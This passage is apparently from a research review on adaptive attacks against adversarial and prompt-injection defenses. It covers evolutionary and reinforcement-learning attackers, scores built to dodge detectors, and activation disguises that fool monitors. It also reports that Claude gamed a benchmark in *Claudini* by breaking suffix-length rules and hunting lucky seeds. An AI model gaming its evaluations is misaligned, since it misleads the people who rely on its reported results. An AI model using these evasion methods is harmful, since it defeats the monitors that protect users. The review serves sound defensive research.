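"The Odds are Odd" shows how this can mislead. It proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Because the noise is random, the paper tested the detector with a combination of EOT and PGD, and the attack rarely succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues found that EOT made the adversarial examples stable under noise, but PGD still pushed the classifier to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and the detector reacted to this abnormal confidence. They instead searched for an image whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture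 from another class, and then added EOT. The classifier was wrong every time and the detector caught none of the images, although the original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They therefore treat old attacks, including old adaptive ones, only as a sanity check.

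### What held up

Adversarial training survived these re-evaluations better than anything else without a mathematical proof. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the developer looks for model weights $\theta$ that solve:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

The inner part uses PGD to find the worst change $\delta$ to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. PGD makes new attacks against the current weights throughout training, so the attacks change as the model improves, unlike those in a stored collection of known attacks.

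Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 for this method, and a later, stronger test lowered the figure to 44%. That drop is small by the standards of this field. However, the model classified 87% of unaltered images correctly, so an attacker could still cause errors on about half of the images it would otherwise have got right.

The protection also depends on the attack used in training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that adversarially trained models mainly resist the types of attack used to train them, and that training takes more computation as the number of PGD steps grows. Training against a weak attack can leave a model less robust than ordinary adversarial training would. This happened with thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net. Each added a component that interfered with the attack during training,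 so the training did not make the model resistant to stronger attacks.

Certified defenses come with a proof that no change within $\epsilon$ can alter the classification of a given image. Such proofs set a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks can set only an upper bound. For one MNIST model, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, brought it down to 93.96% by attacking. Future attacks within the same limit can therefore lower it by at most another 0.64 percentage points.

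But a certificate covers only the changes it describes, so it doesn't guarantee anything against an attacker who exceeds $\epsilon$ or alters the image in another way. As of 2020, certified defenses couldn't match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent of $\epsilon$, since the attacker can rewrite the whole request.

### AutoAttack and the dispute over automation

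Croce and Hein noticed that even researchers who followed published advice on testing often overestimated their defenses. They attributed this to attacks having to be tuned by hand for every defense. They built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that anyone can run with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and reduce their own step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search and needs no gradients. A defense fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

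They ran the package on 49 models from recent papers, none of which had a random component. For all but one, accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Using four different attacks made a large difference in some cases. One model had 89% accuracy against the first version of PGD and 0% against the second.

AutoAttack searches for adversarial examples against the model being tested, so it is much stronger than a stored set of images. But it uses the same methods and losses whatever the defense is. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimal test for new defenses and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

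Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defense completely. For example, AutoAttack left a model defended by k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, while their hand-designed attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, though the two teams may have tested slightly different networks. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, which made up several of the thirteen defenses.

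Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* that adaptive attacks consist of reusable parts, so a program could search for the combination that works best against a new defense. They tested their tool on 24 defenses. For 10 of them, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the rest it did about as well or slightly better.

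This shows that a program can do some of the adapting, but beating AutoAttack doesn't mean it can match a person who has studied the defense. The tool can only combine parts that someone has already put in its search space. In the "Odds are Odd" case, the hard part was realizing that the attack was optimizing for the wrong goal. A program could have found the fix if its options included matching the scores of an ordinary image, but probably not otherwise.

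Researchers have used both approaches. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models. For each model, it lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy.

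## Automated attackers that learn from the defended system's responses

Researchers can attack image classifiers with projected gradient descent, which takes little compute and usually works if the gradient is sound. No equivalent attack exists for language models, so testers use several kinds of automated search, which send an attack to the defended system and use its response to choose the next one. These searches have broken many defenses that did well on static tests, but they are less reliable than the attacks on images, so their failures are harder to interpret.

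### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most of these attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose: the program takes the attacker's goal and whatever it kept from the previous round, and produces a batch of new candidate inputs.
2. Score: it sends each candidate to the target and turns the response into feedback, usually a number and sometimes also written comments.
3. Select: it compares the scored candidates and keeps the most promising.
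4. Update: it uses the survivors and their scores to change what it will propose next, for example by adding them to a pool or adjusting the weights of the model that writes the attacks.

The loop stops when a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out. A static test includes only the scoring step, since the result of one attack doesn't affect the next.

Automated attacks fall into four main families. The table shows how much effort each took in one published setup. Three of the figures come from Nasr's team, and the figure for rewriting comes from the title of a 2023 paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

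| Family | What proposes new candidates | Feedback | Cost in one setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients of the model's loss | Internal access to the model | 500 steps of 512 queries for one attack |
| Rewriting | A language model that reads its earlier attempts | The target's replies, often with a judge's score | About 20 queries |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that varies attempts from a pool | Replies and a graded score | At most 800 queries |
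| Reinforcement learning | A language model whose weights change with the scores | A score for every session of attempts | 32 sessions of 5 attempts for each target |

These query counts aren't directly comparable. A query in gradient search only checks how likely the model is to produce a given text, while a query in the other families usually requires a full reply. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute at first, but the trained attacker can then produce new attacks with little compute.

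### Scoring the whole defended system

An attack can go through all four steps and still ignore the defense. Whether it adapts to the defense depends mostly on the score.

Suppose a detector estimates the probability that each input is an attack (the flag probability), and the system blocks any input above 0.5 before it reaches the model. The attacker has two candidate inputs. Candidate A has a compliance score of 0.9, meaning the model would do nearly everything the attacker wants if it received the input, but its flag probability is 0.95. Candidate B has a compliance score of 0.6 and a flag probability of 0.3.

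An attacker who ranks by compliance picks A, and the detector blocks it. The damage carries over into the next round, because the program will now propose variations on an input that the detector recognizes easily. A better score takes the smaller of the two things the attacker needs:

$$S = \min(\text{compliance},\ 1 - \text{flag probability})$$

A now scores $\min(0.9,\ 0.05) = 0.05$ and B scores $\min(0.6,\ 0.7) = 0.6$. The program keeps B, which gets past the detector, and can then revise it to make the model comply more fully.

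Adding the two quantities would also favor B here, but a sum can mislead the search. A polite greeting might have a compliance score of 0.1 and a flag probability of 0, for a sum of 0.1 + (1 − 0) = 1.1. An attack with a compliance score of 0.5 and a flag probability of 0.45 gets only 0.5 + (1 − 0.45) = 1.05, even though it passes the detector and gets half of what the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem with image detectors by giving no extra credit once the detector stopped rejecting the image.

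Nasr and colleagues designed a separate score for each defense they attacked with reinforcement learning. One of these defenses, Data Sentinel, asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. The score for Data Sentinel therefore combined how likely the target model was to produce the attacker's chosen output with how likely the second model was to repeat the key. The attacker model did badly at first, but it then found a few inputs that partly got past the defense, and its score rose quickly as it refined them. When Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors with evolutionary search, they gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score and its decision.

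Someone attacking a commercial service usually won't see these numbers. He would learn that the system blocked candidate A, but not that the model would have complied or that the detector was 95% sure. This feedback is much coarser, but his attack still takes account of the defense because he can rank a blocked input below one that gets a reply.

The search will also exploit any gap between the score and real success. When Nasr's team attacked a defense called StruQ, the attacker model could choose both the phrase it wanted the target to produce and the text around it. The search produced attacks that repeated a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. These attacks scored highly but showed nothing about the defense. The team checked all its successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

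### Why text is harder to search than images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models make adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. One reason they give is that text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between one token and another, which makes it harder to search for attacks. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large change, so the gradient is often a poor guide to the replacement's effect.

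The attacker's goal is also harder to measure than in attacks on image classifiers, where the classifier's loss directly measures progress. No formula measures how harmful a reply is, so attackers optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. But a model can begin that way and then give useless information.

The space of possible attacks is practically unlimited, because a jailbreaker can write anything of any length, spread it over several messages or invent a persona for the model. Rando and colleagues conclude that optimizing over tokens is extremely inefficient and close to random search. They also note that many successful jailbreaks rely on features that are hard to express as a score, such as a persuasive social situation.

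### Gradient search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, was the best-known attempt to bring the methods of image research to text. It adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request and tries to make the model produce a chosen target text. Let $x$ be the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ the tokens of the target text. The attack tries to minimize:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid \text{request},\ x,\ t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

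Suppose the target text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of producing the whole text is 1%, and the loss is about 4.6. If a new suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance rises to 9% and the loss falls to about 2.4. The model will still usually refuse, but the lower loss shows that the new suffix is better.

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which single-token replacements might lower the loss, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token suffix, there are 640,000 possible replacements at each step and about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. The setup in the table tests about 256,000 candidates in total.

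Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They used GCG, a gradient attack, against only one of the twelve defenses they tested. It did about as well as reinforcement learning, so it can work, but it needs access to the model's internals and a lot of tuning. A defense tested only against GCG with its standard settings has therefore not faced a strong attacker.

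### Language models that rewrite their own attempts

A language model used as an attacker can propose whole sentences instead of single tokens. In PAIR, the method from the "twenty queries" paper, an attacker model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises the jailbreak. TAP, also from 2023, explores several lines of attack as branches of a tree and drops the unpromising ones. Neither method needs gradients, and their jailbreaks read like ordinary text. However, an attacker model may keep revising the same idea and miss more effective attacks.

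The simplest alternative is random search, which changes part of the input at random and keeps the change if the score improves. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates instead of one. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a program samples several past attempts from the pool, some at random and some because they did well, and gives them to a language model along with their scores and the target's replies. The model writes new candidates, which the program tests and adds to the pool. To stop the pool filling with near copies, the program keeps the best candidate for each combination of length and diversity.

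They found scoring the trickiest part. A score that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which essentially turns the attack into random search. The probability of a target text, which GCG uses, wasn't useful here either. Instead, they had another language model read the defended system's response and rate the attempt from 1 to 10. They don't think the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. The search usually stopped improving well before its limit of 800 queries.

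### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the attacker model itself. The model makes a group of attempts on a target, and training makes the better ones more likely in future. In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of this work, the value of attempt $i$ depends on how its score $r_i$ compares with the average of its group of $G$ attempts:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}$$

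Most versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Training makes similar attempts more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This works poorly against a strong defense. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. About 97% of groups of 32 attempts will contain no successes. Every score in such a group is zero, so every $A_i$ is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from it.

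Researchers deal with these sparse rewards in several ways. According to *PISmith* (2026), an earlier method called RL-Hammer trains on an undefended and a defended model together, so that some attempts succeed early. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a learned feedback mechanism that also rewards partial progress. Nasr's team used the target's likelihood of producing the desired text as feedback, since this can improve long before the first success.

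Training also lets testers fit an attacker to one defense. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, trained a separate attacker for each defense it compared. Each attacker practiced on 100 examples, then had ten attempts at each of 1,024 test examples with its weights frozen. These attackers adapt during training but don't learn from their failures during the test. The same is true of SEMA, a multi-turn attacker described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which writes all its messages in advance without seeing the defender's replies.

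*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest reported effort of this kind, an attacker model that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. In a typical exercise, the model could edit one item that the defender would read, such as a web page or an email, and test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. Afterwards it sometimes saw the defender's full response, and often the probability of each token. Attacks that broke the rules of the exercise received no reward.

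The defenders trained alongside GPT-Red, so it had to keep finding new attacks. When the team trained only the attacker, it worked mainly on the defender it had practiced against and did worse on others. This is a drawback for a general-purpose attacker, but much less of one for a tester checking whether a particular defense works. In another experiment, the team trained an early version against nine fixed models and tried the attacks that succeeded against one model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red was finding weaknesses specific to each model.

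GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including changing a price without permission. Practice on a good enough copy can therefore prepare an attacker for a real system.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It reports that GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in a prompt injection exercise that neither had trained on. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the exercise, so the test was adaptive. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better.

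### How much the feedback adds

An attacker with many attempts will do better than one with a single attempt, even if it learns nothing from one attempt to the next. To show that feedback helps, researchers have to give attackers with and without feedback the same number of attempts.

Wallace and colleagues made this comparison with an ordinary language model as the attacker. In one condition the model made independent attempts, and in the other it made the same number of attempts in sequence, with access to the results of earlier ones. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

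*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides similar evidence from a benchmark of 21 scenarios, most of which test prompt injection or the leaking of private information. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get a model that audits suppliers to give a particular company a score of at least 70. The attacker is a language model that has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier inputs, the defender's responses and feedback from the scorer. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

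Jain's team used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 945 contests. In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it rose to 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the contests ended. These figures come from the full paper, while the abstract that Jain's team published with ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

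This gap depends partly on the benchmark's design. The team revised its scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favors a low success rate in the first round. The gap also combines the effects of learning and of having more attempts. A separate experiment on three scenarios isolated the effect of learning by giving all attackers 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those without this history won none of 36. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

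The team also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The replayed inputs worked in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on the other two models. A tester who used successful attacks on one model as a static set for another would therefore miss most of what an adaptive attacker could find.

In another experiment on three scenarios, letting the defender see the earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. The rate fell further, to 15%, when the attacker had instructions written for a continuing conversation. A test that starts a new session for every attempt may therefore overstate the success of an attacker who has to stay in one conversation, though someone attacking a public chatbot can usually open a new one.

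### AI agents that design attacks

In all these methods, a person designs the loop and decides how to score the candidates. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that this part of an adaptive attack can't be automated. Researchers have since tested whether AI agents (language models that can write and run code) can do it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defenses for image classifiers and asked them to write programs that produce adversarial images. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level. Fifty-one of the defenses used code from real research projects, and the other 24 came from a course whose instructors had rewritten known defenses to make them easy to study. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions, the highest share of any agent, but only 13% of the real defenses.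 Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the course versions and 21% of the real defenses.

The agents worked in four stages. Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13, and made a full PGD attack work on 11. Many failures were ordinary software problems, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Others were failures of research judgment. The agent never found a way around obfuscated gradients, although the standard remedies had been public since 2018. Giving the agents the paper that described the defense didn't help.

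The attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the success rates shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what agents can do now.

A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported much stronger results on a narrower task. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published gradient attacks on language models and a program for scoring new ones, and told it to keep developing better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent hadn't seen, the best existing attack got past the filter 47.5% of the time, and the agent's best attack did so 80% of the time. An attacker would still have to get the model that the filter protects to answer.

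The team also had agents develop algorithms on three unrelated models and then used them on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best algorithms made the model produce a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. Producing a chosen word is an easier target than making an assistant carry out an unauthorized action, but the result suggests that part of the unreliability of gradient attacks came from poor algorithms rather than from the nature of text.

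The agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods, and did much worse without the library of published attacks. After running out of real improvements, Claude cheated by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its training score but didn't help on new targets.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should at least survive this kind of automated research. That seems reasonable for defenses whose weights the tester has, but it doesn't settle the argument with Tramèr's team. The agents improved the optimizer for a goal that people had already chosen, whereas breaking "The Odds are Odd" required a new goal. The algorithms also need gradients, so testers can't run them directly against a commercial service.

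Other recent systems try to reuse lessons from earlier attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent that looks up its past successes and failures on similar goals before it proposes an attack. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores explanations of why an attack worked, in a form that later evidence can refute. An explanation may be more useful than a stored attack when the defense changes, because the agent can check whether the weakness is still there.

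### When an automated attack fails

A failed search may mean that the defense works, but it has several other possible explanations, including a weak attack. Testers can check an image attack by removing the limit on distortion, but text attacks have no such limit. The nearest substitute is to run the same attack on the model without its defense, as *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does. If the attack fails there too, it is too weak to test the defense.

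An attacker that succeeds on the undefended model can still fail on the defended one because of uninformative feedback, even if working attacks exist. If a detector blocks every candidate in the first round and returns the same message each time, all the candidates get the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. This resembles the image defenses that hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. A tester can check for the problem by giving the attacker the detector's numerical score.

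The attacker model may also be the problem. Jain and colleagues note that commercial models refuse some requests to produce attacks, which limited what their attackers could find. Nasr's team avoided this in their reinforcement learning attacks by using a model without safety training. Luck also matters. Nasr's team ran the evolutionary search once per scenario, and they think several independent runs would have done significantly better because the results varied so much.

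They describe surviving an automated attack as necessary but not sufficient evidence of robustness. Their results support this, since the automated search failed in about three in ten of the scenarios they also gave to human attackers, while at least one person succeeded in every one of those scenarios.

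## Published defenses re-tested by attackers who knew their design

Nasr and colleagues used these search methods to re-test twelve published defenses. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The study came out in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, published it in 2026.

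The team chose defenses that use a wide range of techniques and tested each with the attack it thought most likely to work. When the attack used reinforcement learning, the team gave the attacker model the section of the developers' paper that explains how the defense works.

The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks such as reading email and encounters injected text meant to make it do something else. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

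### Results for the twelve defenses

In the table, "original" figures come from tests by each defense's developers. "Static" figures come from Nasr's team, which ran a fixed attack template supplied with AgentDojo. The agent in the AgentDojo tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in tests of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The table has no earlier figure for RPO or StruQ.

| Defense | Type | Earlier success rate | Success rate of the adaptive attack | Attack method |
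|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% (static) | 99% | Evolutionary search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% (static) | 95% | Evolutionary search |
| RPO | Prompting | — | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 9.6% and 15.7% on two models (original) | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Training | — | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% (original) | 96% | Evolutionary search |
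| Protect AI | Filter | 15% (static) | 90% | Evolutionary search |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% (static) | 94% | Evolutionary search |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% (static) | 71% | Evolutionary search |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% (static) | 90% | Evolutionary search |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | Near zero (original) | Bypassed in every case | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% (static) | 89% | Evolutionary search |

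These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses because the benchmarks define success differently. Attacks on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while attacks on Data Sentinel had to switch the model from one text-sorting task to another. On AgentDojo, attacks had to make the agent take an unauthorized action. Attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used requests from HarmBench and had to make the model give harmful help.

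### Prompting defenses

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model to focus on the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Both are based on the assumption that injections work by distracting the model from what the user wants. But successful attacks commonly presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help against this, because the model treats the malicious action as part of the task.

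RPO defends against jailbreaks with an optimized passage in the prompt. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time, and attacks using gradient search 96%. The attacks that worked against all three prompting defenses were of the same kinds as those that worked without these defenses.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses do not make an agent more robust. Their AgentDojo results fit this conclusion for three of the four models tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, the search for a working attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defense, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The drop with Spotlighting is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the team ran the search only once per scenario. Spotlighting may therefore help some models, but an attack that works nearly half the time is still a serious problem.

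### Training on known attacks

Circuit Breakers trains a model to redirect its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, when they begin to resemble those that lead to harmful output. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions.

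The developers of all three prepared their training attacks with fixed rules and some optimization. Most of the attacks that beat these defenses imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr's team compares these defenses to the image defenses that failed because their training attacks were weak or prepared in advance.

Training a model on attacks from an adaptive program isn't enough by itself, however. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on static attacks and on attacks that RL-Hammer had found against it. After training, an evolutionary search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5%. The success rate for one family of static attacks that the model hadn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of RL-Hammer's attacks followed two templates, because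 it kept repeating the few formulations that worked.

### Defenses that use a model's activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested its defense against white-box attacks as well as old jailbreaks. One of the white-box attacks targeted the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into before doing anything else. An attacker with access to the model can adjust those numbers directly instead of choosing real words. This removes the main obstacle to searching over text, because the numbers can change by small amounts, as pixels can.

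In the developers' test, the embedding attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against one protected model and 9.6% against the other. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler made three simple changes to the attack and succeeded 100% of the time against both. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which controls how much the embeddings change at each step. They also let the model generate several replies for each attack. As with many of the image defenses, the developers had chosen a suitable kind of attack but hadn't tuned it well.

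Schwinn and Geisler's attack was just as successful against three models without circuit breakers. They consider embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat model for proprietary systems, whose users can't change the embeddings, and recommend them there only as a sanity check. The attack's success therefore didn't prove that anyone could beat Circuit Breakers with ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues later beat it that way, but their attacker received a score based partly on how likely the model was to produce the harmful text, and an outsider might not have access to that likelihood.

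Other defenses leave the model unchanged and add a monitor that reads its activations. The monitor may be a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless cases, or a detector that flags activations unlike normal ones. Other monitors use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features. Developers hope that an attacker who disguises the words can't also disguise what the model computes from them.

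Bailey and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers could bypass all three kinds of detector. The attacker searches for an input that causes the harmful behavior while keeping the model's activations looking normal. An attack designed to fool the second kind of detector also got past probes. The team also let a defender train a monitor on examples of these disguised activations. This training should soon make the monitor robust if there are only a few ways to disguise activations, but the team concluded that there are too many for a monitor to learn them all.

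### Filters

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to distinguish harmless text from known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary filter from Google. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the other three filters.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages. A note asking someone to log a change or notify a colleague is usually harmless, and is an attack only if the user didn't want the agent to act on it. A detector that sees the note out of context can't block it without also blocking many genuine notes.

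PIGuard and Protect AI already blocked too much legitimate work. With either filter, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may therefore come from a threshold that few companies would accept. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of the tasks, but the static template's success rate fell only from 30% to 26%.

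Nasr's team also tested MetaSecAlign with the filters in front of it. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, 82% with Model Armor added and 64% with PIGuard. A second layer can therefore help, but the agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 73% without it.

### Secret checks

Data Sentinel, which relies on a second model repeating a secret key, had already faced some adaptive attacks, and its developers reported that it missed almost none. Nasr's attacker still made the target model look for spam when its task was to judge a text's sentiment, and vice versa. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. One successful attack was much harder to detect because it redefined what the assignment meant instead of telling the model to abandon it.

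MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize what the tools returned in the first. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably comes from the tool output rather than the user's request, so MELON treats it as an attack. To get past this check, an attacker needs an injection that affects only the first run. The search found one in 89% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% with Llama 3.3 70B, and it often succeeded even without a description of MELON.

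### How much of the increase comes from adapting

The search was much stronger than the static template even when there was no defense to study. Against the undefended Gemini agent, the template worked 30% of the time and the search 100%. Against undefended GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 0% and 75%. The table therefore doesn't isolate what attackers gain by studying a defense, and the rise in attack success against Spotlighting from 28% to 99% is mostly evidence that the template was weak.

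The template fails against GPT-5 Mini with or without a defense, so it can't show whether a defense helps that model. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. The search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini with no defense than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defense except PIGuard.

Testers can isolate the effect of adapting by preparing one attack against the undefended system and another against the defended one, then trying both on the defended system. Zhan, Fang and colleagues did this for two of the eight prompt injection defenses they studied in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker white-box access to the agent and the defense.

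One of the two defenses was a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. GCG tends to produce gibberish, so the filter caught many of its attacks, and Zhan's team switched to a method that produces more natural text. The other defense paraphrased incoming text to break up any optimized string. The team got past it by optimizing a string whose paraphrase would still contain the attack.

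| Defense and agent | Success rate of an attack made without regard to the defense | Success rate of an attack made for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both attacks in each row used optimization, so the differences between them are better evidence for the value of adapting than a comparison with a fixed template would be.

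For defenses with a detector, Zhan's team used a combined loss like the one Carlini and Wagner used on images. Its two goals were to make the agent use the attacker's tool and to make the detector classify the text as harmless. One detector, the Protect AI model that Nasr's team later tested, flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the optimized ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent. Because this detector tokenizes text differently from the agents, the search had to work on the two goals in alternating steps.

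Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight defenses. On the Llama agent, the original attacks had worked only 9% of the time even without a defense, so here too some of the increase came from stronger attacks in general. The search targeted only the agent's first action, which limited its success at stealing data, since that takes two steps. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defenses or measure how much each defense interfered with normal use.

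### A second test of seven of the defenses

He et al. retested seven of the twelve defenses that Nasr et al. had tested, using six adaptive attacks and two small models. For each defense, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the seven defenses was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

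The defenses that looked best on static attacks had some of the largest increases. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard went from 5.7% to 50%, MELON from 6% to 30% and MetaSecAlign from 4.5% to 25%. Prompt Sandwiching, which had looked much weaker, rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%. A developer choosing between PIGuard and Prompt Sandwiching from the static results would have picked the one that did worse against an adaptive attacker.

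The comparison exaggerates the increase, however, because the adaptive tests used easier cases. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that the team had selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Each case in the smaller set also counts for 2.5 percentage points, so PIGuard's 50% means 20 cases.

The results also varied greatly with the attack. Against Data Sentinel on Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 7.5% of the time, while an evolutionary search succeeded 50% of the time. Testers who ran only TAP could have truthfully reported that the defense withstood an adaptive attack.

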